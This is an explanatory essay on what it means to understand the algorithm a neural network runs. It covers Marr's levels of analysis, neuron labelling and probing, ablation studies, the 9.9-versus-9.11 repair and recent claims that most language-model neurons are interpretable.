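# What it means to understand the algorithm a neural network runs

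## What is there inside a neural network to understand?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a line of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. People write the outline of the program, but an automatic process called training finds the numbers it multiplies by, and those numbers determine nearly everything the network can do. A network may therefore translate Finnish or solve an equation by a method that no one designed or knows. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the steps a network takes to get from its input to its output.

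### Weights, activations, units and layers

Training sets a network's weights, often called parameters, which then stay the same from one input to the next. As the network processes an input, it computes other numbers, called activations, which change with the input. Each activation belongs to a unit, or neuron, and the units are arranged in layers, with each layer working on what earlier layers produced. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

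A small network shows how weights and activations can amount to a method. It has two inputs, a and b, and a single hidden unit. The unit's weights are 1 and −1, and its activation is a − b when a is larger and 0 otherwise. The output is b plus that activation. For inputs 7 and 5, the activation is 2 and the output is 7. For 3 and 5, the activation is 0 and the output is 5. The network computes the larger of its two inputs, but this description doesn't appear in its weights or activations. A person adds the explanation that the activation is the amount, if any, by which a exceeds b, and that adding this excess to b gives the larger number.

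Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use the same ingredients at a far larger scale. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the transformer, the design nearly all of them share. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each into a list of numbers. A stack of blocks then updates those lists. Attention layers carry information between tokens, so an earlier "baseball" can remove the animal sense from a later "bat". Feed-forward layers, made of units much like the one above, work on each token separately, so a unit there has one activation per token. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next.

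Nobody knows how to choose billions of good weights in advance, so developers train the network instead, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes. They start with random weights and have the network predict the next word of some text. A separate algorithm then nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the right word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times. No one ever specifies a method for arithmetic or any other task.

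### Why a complete record is not an explanation

Anyone with a network's weights can print them all and record every activation on any input. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. But as Quanta Magazine puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation."

A record of activations covers only the inputs someone has already run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no record could cover them all. The weights cover every input, but getting a prediction from them requires running the network, and this doesn't show how the network reached its answer.

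In one sense, a transformer's algorithm is the sequence of matrix multiplications in its code, which people wrote and can read. But every network of the same design runs that code, including one with random weights that produces gibberish, so the code alone cannot explain why a trained network can multiply numbers. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this sense of "algorithm" trivial for a similar reason: it leaves out what the activations represent and what the network does with them.

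In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the point with a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a bend. Quantum physics describes every atom in a differential, but an explanation of quantum fields doesn't answer someone who asks how a differential works, because they are asking about the gears.

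### Three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of what "the gears" are in a system that processes information. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, Marr (1982) distinguishes three levels and illustrates them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derives addition from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should be the same in whatever order the goods are rung up, and the same if the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, and they hold regardless of which numerals the machine uses or how it does its sums.

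The next level down is representation and algorithm. The machine has to write numbers in some form. Thirty-seven can be 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, and multiplication is much harder in Roman numerals. The machine also needs a definite series of steps, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. Marr stresses that several algorithms usually exist for the same task, even once the numerals are fixed.

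The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a cash register with transistors. Two programmers built a tic-tac-toe machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, and it ran the standard algorithm that cannot lose.

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to neural networks. They place weights and units at the bottom level, like neurons in a brain. The chips are lower still, but moving a network to different chips changes nothing of interest here. They place the training objective, predicting the next token, at the top level. The developers know this objective exactly because they chose it.

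Researchers predicted from the objective, without looking inside a model, that models would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. But GPT-4 was not simply computing the count, and the steps it used can't be read off the objective. People know a trained network's objective and every number in it, but not the level in between, which is the steps the network follows.

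Marr had watched his own field get stuck in a similar way. By the 1970s physiologists had found single cells in monkeys that responded to hands, and people talked about a "grandmother cell", one that fires only when one sees one's grandmother. Marr wrote that someone who actually found such a cell would know that it existed, but not why, or how a brain builds it out of the cells before it. His test was whether the finding would let anyone program a computer to do the same job, and finding a hand detector "certainly did not allow us to program one."

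### Two ways to multiply 6 by 13

Multiplication is a convenient example of what the middle level contains. One way to compute 6 × 13 is to add thirteen sixes one at a time, so the running total goes 6, 12, 18 and so on up to 78. Another is to double 6 three times, which gives 12, 24 and 48, or two, four and eight sixes. Since 13 is 1 + 4 + 8, the answer is 6 + 24 + 48 = 78.

The two methods give the same answer for every pair of positive whole numbers, so they are the same at Marr's top level, and no list of correct answers can distinguish them. Their mistakes might, because Marr notes that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Suppose each addition or doubling goes wrong one time in a hundred. For 6 × 13, repeated addition takes twelve steps and doubling takes five, so both are usually right. For 6 × 1,000, repeated addition takes 999 steps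 and is almost never right, while doubling takes fourteen and is still right about 87% of the time. Error patterns like these are good but indirect evidence of which method a machine uses, and they are unavailable if the machine makes no mistakes.

Someone who can look inside the machine has more evidence about which method it uses. If it produces an 18 on the way to 78, it is probably not doubling. A 24 doesn't distinguish the methods, since both produce one. Even the 18 might play no part in the answer, because the machine could compute it and still look up 78 in a stored multiplication table.

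To find out which method the machine is using, we can change the 24 to 25 and let it carry on. If it is using repeated addition, it adds nine more sixes and gets 25 + 54 = 79. If it is using doubling, it doubles the 25 to 50 and includes both in the final sum, which gives 6 + 25 + 50 = 81. If the answer is still 78, the machine was not using that number.

| Value changed | Answer under repeated addition | Answer under doubling |
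|---|---|---|
| 12 becomes 13 | 79 | 84 |
| 24 becomes 25 | 79 | 81 |
| 48 becomes 49 | 79 | 79 |

Repeated addition keeps an error of one the same size wherever it enters, but doubling makes an early error grow. The two methods agree again in the last row, so an experimenter who changed only the 48 would learn that the machine uses that number but not which method it follows.

Researchers can run experiments like this on real networks. Quanta Magazine describes how they overwrite an activation in the middle of a computation, or record activations on one prompt and paste them in while the network processes another. But they don't know in advance where a network stores its 24, or whether it has one. The value may be spread across many units, and any general test of whether a network runs a given algorithm first needs a rule for which activations stand for which step. Another difficulty is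 that, in some cases, researchers have switched off one component and found others taking over its function, which would not happen with either way of multiplying.

### The aim of reverse engineering

Programmers can work out what a compiled program does without its source code, even though the program is a long string of binary instructions with no variable names or comments. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah compares understanding a neural network to this kind of reverse engineering. In his analogy, the weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and units (or directions across many units) to variables.

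The analogy between a neural network and a computer program suggests what to interpret first. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so Olah argues that nobody can interpret the weight before interpreting both activations. The analogy also suggests why the enormous number of possible inputs need not make a network impossible to understand. Programmers read a program's code, which is manageable in size and covers every case, instead of checking every input. Olah expects understanding a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and warns against hoping for short explanations.

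Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, state the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode, the half-formal notation programmers use to sketch an algorithm. The comparison with compiled programs may mislead in one respect. An ordinary program is compiled from source code written by someone with a method in mind, whereas a network is produced by repeatedly adjusting its weights, and how often the result contains a tidy method is an open question.

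Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for complete reverse engineering. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from that goal, which "still feels far out of reach", towards problems where partial understanding already helps. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original aim. It compares testing a model from outside to debugging with print statements, where each experiment yields a few bits of information and the picture may mislead. Understanding the mechanism is like opening a proper debugger and noticing all at once how many of one's assumptions were wrong. The same essay concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding its author can devise.

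### Knowing a related concept and knowing the meaning

Engineers know less about language models than they ordinarily know about their machines. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also contained numbers and generated many more as it ran. They write that its builders could have explained the full meaning of every number and predicted with some confidence how changing it would change the program's play. Finding a concept that a number is related to gives a different sort of knowledge, which they liken to biochemists suspecting that some protein plays a part in Parkinson's disease.

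Deep Blue's builders knew how it chose its moves, but they could not predict those moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. So understanding the algorithm a neural network runs does not require being able to predict every output in one's head, and it would be unfair to hold interpretability to that standard.

An example that Yudkowsky and Soares admire shows how researchers can find what influences a model's answer without finding the algorithm that produces it. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it answered 9.11. They already had a summary of the text that most activated each unit. Some of the units most active on this question were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or verse. When the researchers suppressed those activations,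 the model gave the right answer. This showed that the activations influenced the answer and weren't merely correlated with it, but it didn't reveal the steps by which the model compares two numbers when it gets the answer right.

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that all such work has yielded less than a thousandth of what Deep Blue's builders knew, though they say they did not calculate the figure. Their estimate reflects the state of the field around the start of 2025, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. How much that changes the estimate depends on what understanding a neuron tells us. In the two-input network at the beginning, the label "active when the first number is larger" is true of the middle unit. But someone with only that label would not know that the unit's activation equals how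 much larger the first number is, or that the output adds this activation to the second number, so they would not know that the network picks out the larger number.

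## What does it show that a unit responds to dogs?

Researchers have labeled hundreds of thousands of units, many with labels as simple as "dogs" or "days of the week". A label is a short description of the inputs on which a unit is active. The evidence for a label is usually correlational, meaning that the activation and the concept occur together but nobody has tested what the activation does.

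### How a unit gets its label

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that activated the unit most. If the top twenty all show dogs, people call it a dog unit. But looking only at the top twenty reveals nothing about the thousands of photographs that activated the unit moderately.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used a score instead of human inspection to decide which concept a unit detects. They assembled photographs with labels for about 1,200 concepts, most of them outlined down to the pixel. A unit in an image network typically has a separate activation for each region of a picture, so they could mark the regions where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. For each concept, they divided the area that the marked regions and the concept's outlines both covered by the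 area that either covered, so a perfect match scores 1. They counted a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

A unit can pass that threshold with little overlap. Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, the outlined dogs cover another 1,000, and 100 pixels are in both. The score is 100/1,900, or about 0.05, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though it misses 90% of the dog pixels and 90% of what it marks is something else. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked. They also asked people to judge the labels. For the last of five such layers in a network that recognises scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people, counting only units that people could interpret.

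Text has no outlines to compare with, so researchers use language models to write the labels. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 units in GPT-2, an older model. GPT-4 received excerpts of text along with a unit's activations on them, and wrote a short description. Using only that description, it then predicted the unit's activations on other excerpts. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, though more than a thousand scored 0.8 or more.

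In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce labelled all 458,752 feed-forward units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for about five cents each. They improved the method mainly by generating many candidate labels for each unit and keeping the one with the best score. For one unit, the candidates included "mentions of stability, reliability", which scored 0.08, and word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The first label sounds plausible, and someone who read only a few excerpts could easily have settled for it. The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, slightly better than the 0.55 for labels that people wrote.

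Probing starts from the concept instead of the unit. Researchers collect photographs with and without dogs, record all the activations in one layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from those activations which photographs show a dog. The probe is often just a weighted sum. It can find a concept that is spread over many units, even if none of them would be labeled "dogs" on its own. But because the probe is also trained, some of its success may come from what it has learned and not from what the network has learned.

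### A perfect dog unit

Suppose a unit in an image classifier is active on every photograph of a dog in a test collection and on no others. If every dog in the collection is furry and standing on grass, and no other photograph shows fur or grass, the unit may be responding to fur, to the shape of a dog, to grass, or to some combination that has no name. Testing it on a sheep on a lawn or a hairless dog on a beach would help distinguish these possibilities, but more photographs of the same sort would not.

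Even if those tests confirm that the unit responds to dogs, they don't show whether the rest of the network uses it. The unit's activation depends on its incoming weights, but it affects later layers only through its outgoing weights. If those outgoing weights are all zero, deleting the unit would never change the network's output. Its top twenty photographs, overlap score and written label would still be the same as if the network relied on it, so recording its activation on more photographs would not reveal that it has no effect.

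If the unit's outgoing weights aren't zero, it could, for example, raise the score for "dog" or lower the score for "cat". It might also cancel part of the activation of a wolf unit that also responds to huskies, or combine with a snow unit to raise the score for "sled". In a similar example from OpenAI, a unit that is active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or adding one to a count of sentences. Researchers can also increase a unit's activation, note which words become more likely, and label the unit by those effects. Researchers learn more about the unit's influence this way, but still not the steps by which it contributes to an answer.

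Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 units and replaced each activation with a random mixture of all 256. The mixing loses no information, and the next layer can undo it first, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same. But the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that labels aren't flukes, because trained units match human concepts much better than random mixtures of those units do. It also shows that most of a layer's labels can disappear without changing the function the network computes.

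### Do the selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond to one class of image matter more than units that don't. They measured selectivity by comparing a unit's average activation on its favourite class, *a*, with its average on all other classes, *b*:

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

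A dog unit whose activation averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 8/10, or 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0, and a unit active only on dogs has a selectivity of 1.

They then removed units one at a time by setting their activations to zero (ablation) and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so a unit's selectivity barely predicted its importance. In a network for small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from early layers, and in later layers there was no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of images in a thousand categories, removing highly selective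 units also did no more harm than removing the others.

One objection to removing units one at a time is that the network may be redundant. If it has two dog units and either one is enough, removing one does nothing, even though removing both would badly hurt its ability to recognize dogs. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that this weakness may explain why studies of selectivity disagree. When one research group removed many units together, the results suggested that selectivity helps a little. The kind of selectivity also matters. Ukita found that units tuned to the orientation of an edge matter more than units that aren't, and Morcos and colleagues specify that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur.

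Leavitt and Morcos got around the redundancy problem by penalising networks during training for having class-selective units, so that there would be few dog units, redundant or not. As *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts, the networks didn't need class selectivity to do well, and in some cases learning it made them worse. So a network can be good at recognising dogs without having dog units, though an ordinary network may well use the ones it has. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important early in training, so some of these units may matter more for learning than for what the network does afterwards.

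### What a probe can find in anything

Probes need controls, because a probe with enough capacity can learn almost any distinction. In one control, called a control task, researchers flip a coin to give each word in the vocabulary a meaningless label, then train a probe to predict the labels from a language model's activations. The model cannot have learned the coin flips, so a probe that gets them right has memorised the label for each word. A probe that picks out nouns with 95% accuracy is much less impressive if the same sort of probe gets 93% on coin flips.

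Another control is an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Its activations depend on the input even though it has learned nothing. If photographs of dogs contain more green than other photographs, any unit whose random weights make it respond to green will also respond to dogs, and a layer with hundreds of units will probably have a few of these. A probe can combine them to detect dogs more accurately than any one of them does. So when a method finds as many concepts in a random network as in a trained one, its findings reflect the photographs and the method, and we can learn little from them about what training produced.

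In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made a comparison of this kind inside a trained network when they audited GPT-4's labels for units in GPT-2. They trained probes to detect a label's concept from one or more units and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a single unit, the probe scored 0.60 on a correctly labelled unit and 0.29 on a random one. With sixteen units, a probe on random units did nearly as well (0.69) as one on units that GPT-4 had labelled with the concept or something close to it (0.73).

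The most direct control is to erase the information a probe finds and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, if a probe can tell nouns from verbs, researchers can remove whatever the probe was using from the activations, run the rest of the model, and check whether its predictions get worse. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, called amnesic probing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result that a probe's accuracy in finding a piece of information doesn't necessarily track how important that information is for what the model does. The paper also cites work showing that models encode grammatical properties that their task never required.

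### Testing the labels themselves

In the same audit, Huang and colleagues directly tested 300 written labels, sampled from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6% of all labels). On average, a unit was active on only 64% of the test phrases that its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the phrases on which the unit was active. For example, one unit labeled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday.

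These labels scored so high because the excerpts used to test them rarely exposed their mistakes. Each score came from ten excerpts, five with the unit's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that is active only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but five random excerpts will hardly ever contain "2001".

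They then checked whether the units had the effects their labels implied. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If a group of units carries the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and it can test much more than labels. On most tasks, the units chosen using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as units chosen at random. Units related to numbers did somewhat better. No single unit changed the model's behaviour on any task they tried.

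The effects were much larger when Huang and colleagues instead chose the units whose activations best tracked the relevant words in the task itself. In the first layer, the 20% of units with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. Correlation can therefore be a good way to decide where to intervene if it is measured carefully, though it is a poor substitute for intervening.

### A chip whose algorithm was already known

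Nobody has the right answer to check an explanation of a neural network against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this processor, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Jonas and Kording had a simulation of all 3,510 of its main transistors, could record every one, and ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it.

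Neuroscientists often study a brain region by finding out what an animal can no longer do when the region is damaged. Jonas and Kording did this with every transistor, jamming one at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any one of another 1,565 made no difference. But 186 transistors were necessary for exactly one game. A neuroscientist who found this in a brain might have concluded that some cells were specifically for playing Donkey Kong.

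No transistor in a 6502 is dedicated to Donkey Kong. The transistors form simple circuits, such as one that adds two binary digits, and every program uses the same circuits in its own way. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is probably part of a general circuit that the other two games didn't happen to need while starting up. Jonas and Kording established real causes by intervening, but the obvious interpretation of their results was still wrong.

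Recordings of the transistors were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a cell in the visual system might. But the chip's design shows that these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. A more elaborate analysis of all the transistors together found patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but finding them didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

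A student of computer engineering could briefly explain how the processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right parts of the chip, perhaps to add the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the processor). The chip then saves the result and fetches the next instruction. This explanation hardly mentions individual transistors, and none of the analyses produced it.

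Neural networks are more redundant than the chip, so removing one part is less informative. But researchers can choose a network's inputs freely and set any activation to any value, while Jonas and Kording mostly jammed transistors as three games started up. They say they would have learned more from the damage if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known that chips contain them. Their study shows that "this part is necessary for that behaviour" is a weak finding until someone has a hypothesis about what the part does, but it doesn't show that intervening is hopeless.

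Hu and colleagues give an example from birdsong. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain badly disrupts its singing. When researchers permanently destroy the same region, the singing gets worse but then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could produce the song without the silenced one. Language models can show a related effect, in which later parts partly compensate for one that researchers have removed.

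Recording a unit's activations isn't enough to show what the unit does. A dog unit with zero outgoing weights looks the same in every recording as one that affects the network's output. We can only tell them apart by following the outgoing weights or by changing the activation and seeing what happens. Following the weights is rarely practical in a large model, where one unit's effects pass through dozens of further layers. That leaves changing the activation, which is necessary but not sufficient for finding out what a unit does.

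### Which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11?

The best argument for labels is that they can help researchers find where to intervene. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has more than 450,000 feed-forward units, too many to test by hand for every odd answer, but anyone can search a list of labels. In Transluce's demonstration with this model, the researchers checked the labels of the most active units, especially those active on the word "bigger". They then corrected the model's answer about whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger by suppressing the units labelled for dates and Bible verses.

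The labels came from excerpts unrelated to comparing decimals, but they suggested that the model was treating 9.9 and 9.11 as chapter and verse, an explanation few people would have thought of. That explanation led to a correct prediction about what would happen without those units. Huang and colleagues had found the labels for GPT-2 about as useful as random choice for this purpose, but here the labels led to units that did affect the answer. Yudkowsky writes in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that he had never before seen anyone find an influence inside a model's computation and remove it to fix a mistake.

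He also points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. The corrected answer doesn't settle why the repair worked, because the question has only two plausible answers, and any disturbance large enough to change the model's answer will look like a repair. A useful comparison would be to suppress equally active units with unrelated labels. Another would be to ask the model which of two Bible verses comes later, since suppressing the verse units should make it worse at that.

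There is also another way to fix this mistake. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the same model on 9.8 and 9.11. The model always answered wrongly when the prompt had a question-and-answer format, and always correctly when the format was plainer. Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the plain version into the question-and-answer version, and the model got it right. This worked without singling out units for dates or verses. Perhaps the question-and-answer format makes the model more likely to treat the numbers as verses, and the two repairs interrupt that process at different points. Or perhaps the mistake has a different cause, and both repairs happen to push the model toward the right answer.

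Sandoval's other examples make the verse explanation look incomplete. The model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 and 3.4 with 3.25 in both formats, although 8:12 comes after 8:7 in the Bible and 3:25 comes after 3:4. 9.11 may be a special case because of the attacks. The paper is carelessly written in places (its text and table give different numbers of pairs that the repair works for), so I wouldn't put much weight on any one of these examples.

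A person can compare 9.9 with 9.11 as decimals, by writing the first as 9.90 and comparing 90 with 11, or as Bible verses, by comparing 9 with 11. The Transluce labels suggest that the model may have been doing the second, but researchers can suppress some units and get a better answer without finding a 9, an 11 or a comparison between them. They could test for the method itself by finding the activations that represent the 11 and changing them. If the model is comparing verse numbers, its answer should stay wrong when the 11 becomes a 10 and become right when the 11 becomes an 8.

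## If nearly every neuron had a label, would the network be understood?

In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that nearly every neuron in a modern language model has a function that people can name. Much of the field had believed that most neurons were mixtures that couldn't be interpreted. If he is right, researchers could soon have a nearly complete list of a network's parts, but they would still need to work out how much of the algorithm that list contains.

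### Neurons with several jobs

Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. The most famous example, in an early image classifier called InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons uses a combination of neurons for each concept instead of a single neuron.

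Four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair, because four neurons form six pairs. Suppose cats activate neurons 1 and 2, cars activate 1 and 3, and sleds activate 3 and 4. Neuron 1 then responds to cats, cars and one other concept, but a later layer can still recognise a cat when neurons 1 and 2 are both active. The scheme fails when a cat sits on a sled, because all four neurons are active and all six concepts seem to be present. It works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, which is true of nearly everything a photograph could show.

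If networks work like this, labelling neuron 1 is pointless. Researchers at Anthropic instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a much longer list. People then label the features. In 2023 the researchers reported in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they had split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew text.

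Rewriting a network's activations with a sparse autoencoder loses some information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders at a single layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing an algorithm would mean inserting autoencoders at several layers, so a researcher could end up explaining a much worse model than the original.

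A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, either, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose cats raise the activations of two neurons, while cars raise the first and lower the second. Two neurons are enough to represent two concepts without superposition, but each neuron still responds to both.

### The cat and the car again

Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his new view that the famous "cat or car" neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. This changes the neuron's label but not its activations. The new label is better if it predicts something that "cat or car" doesn't, for instance that the neuron will respond to a V when no cat or car is present. But later layers still have to distinguish cats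 from cars, and "V shape" doesn't explain how they do that.

His second correction concerns a circuit he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature out of the way, for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination", and says he knows of no other published example. This finding is a stronger kind of evidence than a new label, because it depends on what later neurons do with the activations.

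He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If superposition were the explanation, the neurons in the smallest networks should instead have responded to the most unrelated things.

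Cammarata explains most of the remaining odd mixtures differently, through what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it extends to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but its training history shows how they are connected.

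Evidence beyond Cammarata's is mixed on whether neurons are the right parts to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that circuits built from a language model's own neurons could be as small as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in the image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the directions across many neurons along which activations vary most. The most important components accounted for more of what the network did, and people found them easier to interpret. AlexNet dates from 2012, though, and Cammarata's retraining results suggest that old designs produce messier neurons.

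### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's best-known figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7% have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The simple unit in the two-input network could only output zero or a positive number, but neurons in many recent language models can also output negative numbers. A positive activation adds a scaled copy of the neuron's outgoing weights to the later computation, and a negative one subtracts it. Cammarata counts the two signs separately because they can occur on different text and have opposite effects, so a neuron with one job at each pole may have two jobs.

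He contrasts the 90% with a 2023 figure from OpenAI's project to label GPT-2's neurons, which found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The two audits used different models, tools and standards of success, and one counted neurons while the other counted poles. Labelling has clearly improved a great deal, but we can't tell from the jump from 1.7% to 90% how much of the increase comes from cleaner networks and how much from better tools or a more lenient standard.

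The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron responds strongly only to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Another responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. At a high threshold, each neuron counts as responding to one subject, and lowering the threshold adds related subjects. Cammarata estimates from small samples that roughly 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations count. He says he doesn't think a single score matters much, and that he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

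The essay drew enthusiastic reactions, but three well-known researchers were less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford, who had worked on the audit of GPT-4's labels, said that it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because someone could know the main function of nearly every pole but hardly any of the steps that lead from one to another. Cammarata says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

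### Testing the descriptions

Potts's complaint came before the essay's technical companion. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested similar claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This kind of model divides the neurons in a feed-forward layer into many groups, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token.

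They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's habit of trusting strong activations over weak ones. But loss is averaged over a lot of ordinary text, so a small rise could hide serious damage to something the model rarely does.

Next they sorted each neuron's activity into what they call modes, according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used it. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They also found some truly polysemantic neurons, and acknowledge that whether a neuron has one job can depend on what people count as one concept. A mode contains more information than a label because it includes some of the neuron's connections.

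They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, and gave these to another model to use in three tests:

- Using a description, the model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text.
- It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using its predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
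- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results. Random text rarely contains the cases that would expose a slightly wrong label, so GPT-4's label "days of the week" scored high for a neuron that did not activate on "Thursday". The token-by-token test is much harder to pass with a vague description. Even in that test, the description only has to supply the neuron's activation, and the real network computes everything that follows.

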